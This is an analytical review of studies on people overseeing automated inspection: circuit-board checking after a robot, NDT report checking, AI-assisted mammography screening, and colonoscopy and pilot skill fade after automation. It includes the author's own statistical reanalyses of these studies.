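Autonomy could help people find flaws but make them worse at catching the robot's mistakes. A technician who concentrates on the ultrasonic trace may interpret each echo better but fail to notice that the crawler has skipped a strip. An experiment could measure both effects by placing known flaws along a route and having the crawler occasionally skip a section or lose probe contact. Trained inspectors would do the task with both manual and autonomous steering, in varied order, and the researchers would count the flaws and robot errors the inspectors caught. Without such a test of its particular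 robot, a manufacturer can reasonably claim that autonomy makes steering easier, but not that it improves inspection.

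## Experiments in which a person checks a machine's findings

In most of the robot experiments, the robot moved itself while the person looked for defects. When a machine also searches for defects, the person has to check the ones it has marked and find the ones it has missed. Researchers have tested this arrangement mainly with images on a screen, and more often with students or trainees than with working inspectors.

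### The circuit board experiment

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 worked after an industrial robot arm called Panda, which had supposedly inspected each board and put red marks around the defects. They had to find anything the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. This arrangement falls between two of the four divisions of labour, because the person searches the whole board, as in a separate inspection, but can see what the robot has flagged.

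The experimenters staged the robot's inspection and prepared its marks themselves, so they could choose which defects it would appear to miss. Students watched the robot hold a webcam over trays of boards, then heard it moving behind a partition while they worked. The students who worked alone also saw and heard the robot, but believed it was inspecting a different set of boards. The robot's noise and presence are therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

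The images came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the last, or 5 of 96 overall. The task took about 90 minutes, and nobody received feedback. By the last block, students working after the robot had seen it find 72 defects without a mistake.

Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the image each student uncovered and how long it took.

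Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five critical defects (85%), while those working after the robot found 3.30 (66%). The two groups searched in much the same way, uncovering about 90% of each image on average and speeding up from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to 11 in the last two. Both groups also said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task.

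### Looking without attending

Cymek and colleagues infer that students working after the robot moved the window as before but paid less attention to what it showed. They argue that speed does not explain the missed defects, because students working alone were just as fast and found about 80% of all defects. Skipped areas do not explain them either, because students uncovered 87.5% of each image even in the block with the lowest coverage. If defects were spread evenly, the hidden part would contain about 0.6 of the five defects, but students working after the robot missed 1.7.

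Other experiments have had similar results. In one, described by Cymek and colleagues, people opened the information they needed to catch an automated aid's error, but missed the error and did not know afterwards what the information had been. In another, most pilots looked at the flight mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

The inference is plausible, but the experiment did not measure attention directly. The mouse recordings show where the window was, not what the student was looking at or thinking about. The statistical comparison of area and time covered only the first three blocks, but the robot's misses came in the fourth. The averages for that block do not suggest a sudden change in how people searched.

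The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. About one image in four contained a defect, so students working alone found them regularly. Students working after the robot saw 240 images without an unmarked defect. People tend to miss rare targets more often even when they work alone, so social loafing may not have caused the lower score. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a group that works alone on boards where defects are equally rare.

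The size of the drop is also uncertain. A rough 95% range for the difference between the groups is 0.1 to 1.8 defects out of five. The published test statistic (Z = −1.83) gives a p-value of about 0.03 in a one-sided test for the predicted drop and about 0.07 in a two-sided test. Scores also varied more among students who worked after the robot, so some of them may have searched as well as anyone.

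The participants were students in a single session who knew that researchers would analyse their work. Onnasch says in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. That may be true, but trained inspectors might also be better at keeping their attention on the images, and the experiment tested neither possibility.

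### The arithmetic of a double check

When a person checks a robot's work, a defect gets through if the robot misses it and the person then misses it too. If the person never removes a correct mark,

share missed by both = *r* × *h*

where *r* is the share of defects the robot misses, and *h* is the share of *those* defects that the person also misses. In the circuit board experiment, *r* was 5 ÷ 96, or 5.2%. Students working alone missed 15.4% of the five critical defects, and students working after the robot missed 34%.

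| Arrangement | Calculation | Share missed | Missed per 10,000 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 5 ÷ 96 | 5.2% | 521 |
| Robot, then a person who searches as well as when alone | 5.2% × 15.4% | 0.8% | 80 |
| Robot, then a person who searches as the students did | 5.2% × 34% | 1.8% | 177 |

The students still caught about two-thirds of the defects the robot missed, but they let through more than twice as many as they would have if they had searched as well as they did alone.

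Engineers often calculate the value of a second check by multiplying the robot's and the person's error rates, each measured separately. This assumes the errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to miss a defect the robot missed than one it found. In that case, *h* is the person's ordinary miss rate.

But if the robot missed mostly faint defects, and people overlooked half of those, the share missed would be 5.2% × 50% = 2.6%, even if everyone paid full attention. The circuit board experiment leaves out this problem because both groups faced the same five defects. It measures only how much less well people search after the robot. In a real inspection, both problems could occur together.

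A drop in people's attention can cancel out a large improvement in the robot. Suppose an older robot missed 11.5% of defects, and people checking it searched as well as they did alone. Together they would miss 11.5% × 15.4% = 1.8%, the same as the better robot with its less attentive checkers. Replacing the old robot with the new one would more than halve the robot's miss rate without reducing the number of defects that got through.

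### When the first inspector is a person

People also search less carefully after a reliable human colleague. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, summarised by Cymek and colleagues, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. The students working after the robot, by contrast, kept up their visible effort, so a manager watching them would have had less warning.

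In an experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the monitoring of an automated system made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so having a second person brought no benefit. This loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance.

Not every experiment has found a loss. Linda Onnasch and a colleague had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Participants worked equally fast and accurately in all conditions, although those with a robot tended to report less effort. Filling bags is a poor test for inspection because anyone can see that a bag is unfilled, but not that a defect has been overlooked.

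Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied double checks with a group of mostly NDT trainees, along with some researchers and trainers. They read 20 ultrasonic images of copper parts from canisters for spent nuclear fuel. The images contained 37 indications, which are signals strong enough to need reporting, and participants had to find each one and measure its size.

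Her first experiment tested whether people become careless when they expect someone to check their work. Twenty-nine people did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing that a partner would repeat it after them. They performed about equally well both times, missing one indication on average. However, they completed both conditions within about two hours and may have taken little notice of the different instructions.

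In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report that another inspector had supposedly written. Bertović had put 13 errors in it: three missing indications, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. She told some participants that the inspector had years of experience and expected them to check less carefully, but the claim had no measurable effect. Participants could see that about a third of the report was wrong, and on average they rated their own work above the inspector's.

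The corrected reports had fewer missing indications and false alarms than the original, and about as many wrong sizes. Bertović suggests that the checkers worked harder to make up for a poor partner, an effect psychologists call social compensation.

This result contradicts the circuit board experiment less than it seems to. Bertović's checkers did better than the faulty report they were given, but a checker could do that by noticing one of the three missing indications and changing nothing else. She had no group that searched the same images without a report, so the experiment cannot show whether people searched better or worse than they would have alone.

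The two experiments also differ in how good the first inspector was. The robot had a perfect record for three-quarters of the session, while the errors in Bertović's report were obvious. She describes an earlier experiment in which students checked transcripts and made more errors when they thought they had a reliable partner than when they worked alone or with a less reliable one. If the pattern holds for robots, people will check a robot's work less well when the robot seems reliable.

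### Trainees who checked an automated aid

Bertović's third experiment replaced the human inspector with software. Seventy trainees took part, and she analysed the results of 68. The trainees received seven eddy-current images of canister welds, containing 36 indications, and a list of findings that the software had supposedly produced. The list had seven planted errors: three missing indications, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. Half the trainees read that the software was almost always correct, and the other half that it was not always correct. The wording did not affect how they rated the software afterwards.

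| | Software's list | After the trainee's check (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of indications found | 91% | 94% |
| Share of found indications with the correct size | 94% | 86% |
| Missed indications | 3 | 2.1 |
| Sizing errors | 2 | 4.8 |

The trainees found some of what the software had missed but made the measurements worse. On average they accepted 3.8 of the seven planted errors, and every trainee accepted at least one. 71% of them changed at least one correct size to a wrong one, and 15% misjudged whether a correctly listed indication belonged in the report.

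Trainees who accepted more of the software's errors were neither more nor less likely to alter its correct results (r = −0.09), and about 60% both accepted several errors and spoiled correct entries. These results do not fit well with the view that trainees accepted errors because they trusted the software too much and spoiled correct entries because they trusted it too little. Bertović suspects that many of the wrong sizes came from misunderstanding the measuring rule or entering values in the wrong spreadsheet. If so, telling people to trust the software more would not have prevented them.

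Screen recordings, available for 44 trainees, give some idea of how the planted errors were missed. Everyone opened all seven images, but only 57% zoomed in on every indication and 39% measured every one, although the instructions required both. Those who accepted two or three of the missing indications had zoomed in much less than those who accepted one or none (d = 1.56, where 0.8 counts as large). A small part of this gap arises because trainees who noticed a missing indication would normally zoom in on it. But the gap is so large that most of it probably reflects a difference in how thoroughly people checked.

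In the circuit board experiment, by contrast, people searched nearly everything and still missed defects. A company could use its software logs to detect skipped steps, but not to find inspectors who open every image without paying attention.

Trainees who spotted their first software error among the first seven indications accepted 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who spotted one later. Spotting an error early may have made trainees more careful, or careful trainees may have spotted errors sooner. All the trainees met an error within the first ten indications, which would be unusual with good inspection software.

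Bertović had no group that worked without the software, so her results do not show that it made people worse at finding defects. In a flight simulation she cites, people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while people without one noticed 97%.

Her results do show that the double-check formula needs another term, because a checker can also throw out correct findings:

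share missed = *r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *w*

Here *w* is the share of the machine's correct findings that the person wrongly rejects. Bertović's trainees wrongly rejected about 1% of the software's correct detections. Applying that rate to the circuit board figures adds 0.9% to the share missed, raising it from 1.8% to 2.7%.

When the machine finds nearly all the defects, even a low rate of wrong rejections matters, because the rate applies to every defect the machine finds. With a robot that finds 94.8% of defects, a rise of one percentage point in *w* does as much harm as a rise of 18 points in *h*. Training people only to be suspicious of the robot could therefore do more harm than good if it also leads them to remove more correct marks.

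### Choosing what the person looks at

A person can check part of an inspection and leave the rest to a machine. Colin Drury, an industrial engineer, studied shared inspection by separating the search for flaws from the decision about which ones matter. In 1983 he and Murray Sinclair compared inspectors with a prototype machine that examined small steel cylinders. The machine located most of the flaws but was worse than the inspectors at judging them. This result favours having the machine search and the person decide, at least with the technology of the time. Drury and other colleagues later tested hybrid systems, in which the designer could assign search and decision separately to the person or the computer.

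Software can now also take over much of the decision. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to share the work. A robot arm rolled an ultrasonic probe over two carbon-fibre samples, of a kind used in aircraft, that contained 36 artificial defects.

Three programs analysed the data. One searched a top-down map of the sample, another flagged unusual cross-sections, and a third examined the full three-dimensional scan. The third was much slower, taking almost four minutes for the first sample, while the map program took a fraction of a second.

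| Arrangement | What the person does | Result with 36 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Operator assistance | Reviews all the data, with suggestions from the software | The map program missed none and made 4 false calls; the cross-section program missed 3 and made 7 |
| Partial automation | Decides only where the first two programs disagree | The programs agreed on 33 defects and left 14 disputed places, of which 3 were defects |
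| High automation | Supervises while the third program settles disagreements | The programs found all 36, with no false calls |

High automation took 94 seconds for one sample and 57 for the other. Tunukovic and colleagues report that an operator typically needs 40 minutes for a sample about twice the size, and at least another hour if it contains defects.

No operators took part in this comparison. The partial arrangement would find every defect if the person judged all 14 disputed places correctly, but the researchers did not test whether anyone would. They also relied on their own judgement to rate workload and risk. They rate the workload under operator assistance as very high, the same as for fully manual analysis, and expect that as automation increases, workload will fall and the risk of failure will rise.

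Partial automation could help people stay attentive, because it gives them a short list of difficult cases, about one in five of which is a real defect. A technician with 14 such cases has more reason to look closely than one who has to recheck hundreds of images that the software has probably judged correctly.

The drawback is that a defect missed by both programs causes no disagreement, so neither a person nor the third program, which examines only disputed places, checks it. This did not happen with any of the 36 defects, but the sample is small. If the two programs both missed 8% of defects, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no joint miss among 36.

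The two programs are also not fully independent. Before either analyses the data, the same procedure removes the echo from the far side of the material. This can also remove part of the signal from a defect near that side, where the cross-section program missed two defects. The map program found both, but both programs might have missed a fainter one for the same reason. To estimate how often this happens, a company would need people to check the data from some of the areas that both programs had passed.

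### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of sharing visual inspection with a machine comes from breast cancer screening. It involved no robot, but a radiologist searching X-ray images for rare tumours does similar work to a technician searching scans for rare cracks.

A 2004 experiment described by Bertović suggested that software can make radiologists miss cancers. It used 60 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer. The software marked ten of the cancers correctly, put its marks in the wrong place for eleven, and did not mark the other nine. Experienced readers who saw the software's output found fewer of the incorrectly marked and unmarked cancers than readers who worked without it. As in most laboratory studies, cancers and software errors were far more common than in practice.

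*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial under real conditions. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 and above.

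| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that screening detected.

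Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to interim results reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The saving came from having fewer examinations read twice. If a share *q* of examinations gets a second reading, each examination needs 1 + *q* readings on average instead of 2, which saves a fraction (1 − *q*) ÷ 2 of the readings. A 44% saving therefore means that about 12% of examinations had two readers.

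The trial's main purpose was to check that this saving did not lead to more interval cancers. The rate in the AI-supported group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an upper limit below 1.20, so the AI-supported reading passed. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

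The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the extra detections may not all have helped patients. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI-supported group and 260 in the other. The AI-supported group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional 80 or so would probably not have come to light during follow-up. Radiologists may have caught some of these a screening round early, which can help the patient, but others might never have caused harm.

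For inspection, the trial is good evidence that software can decide where to use a second reader without making the overall results worse. Its conditions were also more realistic than those in the laboratory, because cancers were rare. Only about 8 women in 1,000 in the AI-supported group had one, whereas the circuit board students were given 24 defects in every 80 images.

The published figures do not include how well radiologists caught the software's errors, such as cancers with a low risk score or no mark. Their performance on those cancers could have worsened, as it did in the 2004 experiment, while their overall performance improved because the software helped with many others. Similarly, students inspecting circuit boards with the robot were worse at finding the five defects it missed, but together they and the robot missed about 1.8% of all defects, compared with roughly 20% for a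 student working alone.

A company could run a similar trial by assigning scans at random to one of the two reading methods. To measure oversight as well, it would need separate results for the flaws that the software missed. It would also have to wait for missed flaws to be discovered, which could take much longer than the mammography trial's two-year follow-up because tanks are inspected only every eight to ten years.

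## Studies of skill before and after automation

The Swedish mammography trial measured how well radiologists and software performed together, but not how well radiologists who were used to the software could read without it, as they would have to if it failed. Bainbridge predicted that skills would deteriorate without use. The most direct tests of this come from colonoscopy, where researchers have compared what physicians find without AI before and after a period of working with it.

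In the colonoscopy studies, the AI helps the physician inspect the colon, but the physician still steers the endoscope by hand. These studies therefore provide evidence about how well people spot defects, but not about whether they forget how to steer. The best evidence on control skills comes from airline pilots and from novices learning to use surgical robots.

### How to measure skill fade

To measure skill fade, researchers test people without the machine, let them use it for a while, and then test them without it again. An inspection company could do this with test pieces that contain known flaws. Researchers who study routine colonoscopies don't know how many patients have a growth, so they count how often the physician finds one. That rate depends on the patients as well as on the physician:

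detection rate = share of patients with a growth × share of those patients in whom the physician finds one

Suppose 40% of patients have a growth and a physician finds one in 71% of those patients. The detection rate, meaning the share of all patients in whom the physician finds a growth, is then 28.4%. It would fall to 22.4% if the physician found growths in only 56% of affected patients. It would also fall to 22.4% if the physician's skill stayed the same but only 31.5% of the next group of patients had a growth.

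Even a real drop in unaided performance can have different causes. An expert may have lost a skill through lack of practice, which should happen gradually and last until the expert relearns it. A novice who has always had the machine's help may never have acquired the skill, so there is no earlier level to compare with, and researchers need a comparison group of novices who trained without the machine. Or people may still have the skill but look less carefully when the aid is off because they are used to its help. This effect could begin within days and end soon after the aid is permanently removed.

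### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on randomly scheduled days and stayed off on the others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after it. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give physicians time to get used to the software.

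The 19 physicians had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for 27.6 years on average. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the physician finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. Patients of physicians with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later.

| Unaided colonoscopies | Before AI | After AI |
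|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| With a cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 226 to 569, or 0.40, before AI and 145 to 503, or 0.29, afterwards, which gives an odds ratio of 0.73. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex and for differences between physicians, Budzyń and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

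The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not fall. Physicians found only about 50 before AI was introduced and 40 afterwards, so the study could have missed a moderate decline. Still, the drop in detection seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths.

The decline also varied a lot between centres, as the published counts show.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate after AI | Change in percentage points |
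|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest initial adenoma detection rates had the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good three months would probably have done worse in the next three anyway. The decline was also concentrated in a few physicians. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the physicians would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for two-thirds of that shortfall.

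### Objections and replies

After AI was introduced, the random schedule set which days it was used, but patients were not randomly assigned to the "before" and "after" groups. The "after" patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62) and more often men (45%, compared with 38%). Budzyń and colleagues correctly reply that having more men should have raised the detection rate. However, having younger patients should have lowered it. Their adjustment included both age and sex and barely changed the result, but it only separated patients under 60 from those 60 and over, and it could not correct for anything the clinics did not record. For more than a third of the patients, the researchers did not know the reason for the colonoscopy.

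Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the article does not explain in detail how patients entered the study. The counts for the four centres before AI are surprisingly even, at 197, 198, 199 and 201. This suggests a quota of about 200 per centre rather than every eligible procedure in three months, though it could be a coincidence. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long the physicians spent searching as they withdrew the endoscope.

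Workload is another possible explanation. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried physicians might find less. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. If these patients filled slots that screening had left empty, the physicians' total workload may not have risen much. But the suspension could also have changed the kind of patient they saw, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that it may have distorted the result.

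The colonoscopies with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, physicians found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than without AI before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20%, so with the same patients and skill, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. Something seems to have lowered detection in the colonoscopies with AI too. A change in patients could explain this, as could physicians being less careful in general, since the software can mark only what they bring into view.

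From these figures, Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that physicians in the control groups of earlier trials may also have performed worse than usual because they sometimes worked with AI. If so, those trials would have overstated how much AI helps. Zhou considers the suggestion hard to support without checking whether the control physicians in each trial had used AI.

Budzyń and colleagues compared only the three months before and the three months after automation because experienced physicians' skills were unlikely to change much in that time for other reasons. But Osmani asks whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill that quickly, or whether the physicians had only changed their habits.

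van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish article's title, suggest a kinder interpretation. Physicians may practise spotting polyps less because the software does it, and put the effort into exposing more of the colon's lining or judging what they find. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills that physicians need without AI. The Polish data neither support nor rule out such a gain elsewhere. In their published reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as a way to generate hypotheses and ask for rigorous trials.

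### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reported a prospective trial in June, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen physicians at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having previously done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori also took part in the Polish study.

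The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the physician found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

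The inexperienced physicians' detection increased significantly while they had AI (odds ratio 1.43), but the experienced physicians' did not. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Among the experienced physicians, three got better and three got worse.

The odds ratio of 1.03, which accounts for differences between physicians, shows almost no change in the inexperienced group's rate. The apparent lasting gain in the group's raw rate, 36.3% after AI, is mostly due to who did the work. Three of the seven physicians did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates.

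That odds ratio is not adjusted for differences between patients, however. In the last phase, the inexperienced physicians saw older patients and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom they had found polyps less often. Both changes should have raised detection. The last phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, long enough for a beginner to improve through practice alone. These factors could have masked a small loss of skill among the inexperienced physicians. The experienced physicians' patients changed much less, so their odds ratio of 0.93 is easier to interpret.

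### Whether the two studies disagree

The Norwegian confidence intervals exclude an effect as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69. Their lower limits are 0.79 for inexperienced physicians, 0.76 for experienced ones and 0.82 overall. But the Polish estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. An odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both the Polish interval and the Norwegian one for experienced physicians. For someone who starts with a detection rate of 28.3%, this would mean a fall to between 23% and 26%.

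A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios for experienced physicians gives a p-value of about 0.07. The studies' estimates therefore differ in direction, but the difference is not clear evidence of a conflict.

The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured different things. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, confirmed under a microscope. The Norwegian rate leaves out polyps under 5 mm, relies on the physician's estimate of size, and includes some polyps that are not adenomas. If physicians in both countries had started to miss more tiny adenomas but no more large ones, the Polish rate would have fallen but the Norwegian rate would not have. The steady number of advanced adenomas in the Polish study fits this explanation.

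The studies also differed in timing. The Polish physicians were switching between days with and without AI when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian physicians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once physicians stop using AI.

Finally, the experienced Norwegian physicians may never have come to rely on the software, and if so, losing it would have had little effect on their performance. The software did not help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it.

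### Lost skill or slackening

If the Polish decline was real, slackening explains it better than lost skill does. The physicians did 47% of the colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so they never stopped practising. Each did only about 39 of the AI-assisted colonoscopies in the analysis, although they had also used the software in some of the excluded procedures and perhaps in screening. The experienced Norwegians each did about 180 with AI, and their unaided detection hardly changed. If each assisted procedure eroded skill, detection should have declined more in Norway.

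Budzyń and colleagues also lean towards an explanation based on attention, suggesting that people who rely on an aid become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues in which physicians' eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was marking polyps, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments studied people while they had or expected AI support, so they show how a habit of looking less might start, but not that it persists on days without AI.

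To tell slackening from lost skill, researchers would need to examine the days after the aid is switched off. Slackening should be worst in the first few procedures and then fade, whereas a lost skill should take much longer to return. The Norwegian averages cover the whole last phase, so they could hide a brief dip at its start.

Slackened effort can be as dangerous for oversight as lost skill while it lasts. If flaw-detection software fails without warning, the technician's performance that afternoon matters more than how they would perform a month later.

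### Three years of data from Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed physicians at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so the physicians worked both with and without it throughout, as in Poland. The analysis matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

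The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum, which in its simplest form is a running total that compares each result with an expected rate. If the expected rate is 25%, a colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and one that does not subtracts 0.25. A physician who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients ends at zero, and one who finds them in 35 ends at +10. A curve that bends downwards over time would suggest fading skill.

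Okumura and colleagues found no such decline in the unaided colonoscopies. Physicians improved if their detection rate before AI had been at least 25%, and those who had started lower did not change significantly. This study had the longest follow-up of the colonoscopy studies, and its results are evidence against a steady loss of skill. But three years of experience could have offset a loss by improving the physicians' unaided work. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports 53 physicians, which means an average of only about 44 unaided colonoscopies each over the three years, too few to follow any one person's skill.

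*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls it the first robust evidence against deskilling, but notes that the research team included developers of the software and that no beginners took part. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced physicians, when all 19 physicians in that study were highly experienced.

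Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that physicians found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas without AI than with it. They suggested that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the cancers and high-grade adenomas were large and unlikely to be missed, so the two groups of patients had probably differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

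The reply gives the 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas found without AI as 1.8% and 4.6%, but with 2,356 patients those counts are 1.3% and 3.4%. The corresponding counts with AI were 16 and 72. Based on the counts, the p-value for the difference in cancers is about 0.03, rather than the published 0.001, and the difference in high-grade adenomas could be due to chance. If the researchers are right that the patients differed, though, the comparison of ordinary adenomas is also less reliable.

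### Trainees who learn with AI

Unlike these studies, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) included people who had AI from the start. It compared three Polish physicians who trained with AI with three who trained without it. Training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each physician did after training, all without AI.

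The AI-trained physicians found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5%, compared with 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught trainees to examine the colon in detail. However, the AI-trained physicians also took about a minute longer to withdraw the endoscope, although withdrawal time was missing for 38% of patients.

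One would expect the opposite if AI kept novices from learning. But the study's confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, from 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, treats the 6,000 patients as independent, even though the study compares two groups of three trainees. The unaided detection rates of the inexperienced physicians in Norway had a standard deviation of about 7 points after removing chance variation. If the Polish trainees varied as much, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 7 × √(2 ÷ 3), or about 5.7 points. A gap of 5 points could easily come from which trainees happened to be in which group.

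The trainees also had human supervisors, who could correct them when they missed something or waited for the software. A technician who learns alone from software that marks every flaw might do worse. *Augmentation or erosion* by Sánchez (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI "does not establish how large or lasting such effects are". That seems right for experts, and there is even less evidence about novices.

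### Flying by hand

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than endoscopists, and it takes over control of the aircraft as well as some of the pilots' thinking. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off.

The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. The researchers suggested that pilots keep these abilities only if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies.

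Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so their weak performance on the thinking tasks does not prove a decline. The contrast between the two kinds of skill is more convincing because both were measured in the same pilots and the same simulator.

A 1998 meta-analysis of skill decay by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found a similar contrast. It combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. Performance had barely declined right after training, but after more than a year without practice it was 1.4 standard deviations lower. An average person would then perform about as well as someone at the 8th percentile did at the start. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and less on tasks that depend on speed than on those that depend on accuracy.

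These figures are for people who stopped practising completely. Few pilots or inspectors do that, so 1.4 standard deviations probably overstates their loss of skill. The finding about types of task applies to them better. A crawler operator who takes over after months of autonomous runs may still handle the joystick well, but be less able to work out from the camera picture where the crawler is or why it has stopped. Interpreting a faint echo is also a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so it is among the skills that fade faster.

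Hand control can also fade. In their reply about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues cite *Flying the needles*, a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, as evidence that too much automation weakens pilots' manual skills. In it, long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew a simulated approach by hand less accurately than short-haul pilots did. The study measured precision, which may reveal a loss of skill that doesn't get a pilot into difficulty.

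### Learning to steer with help

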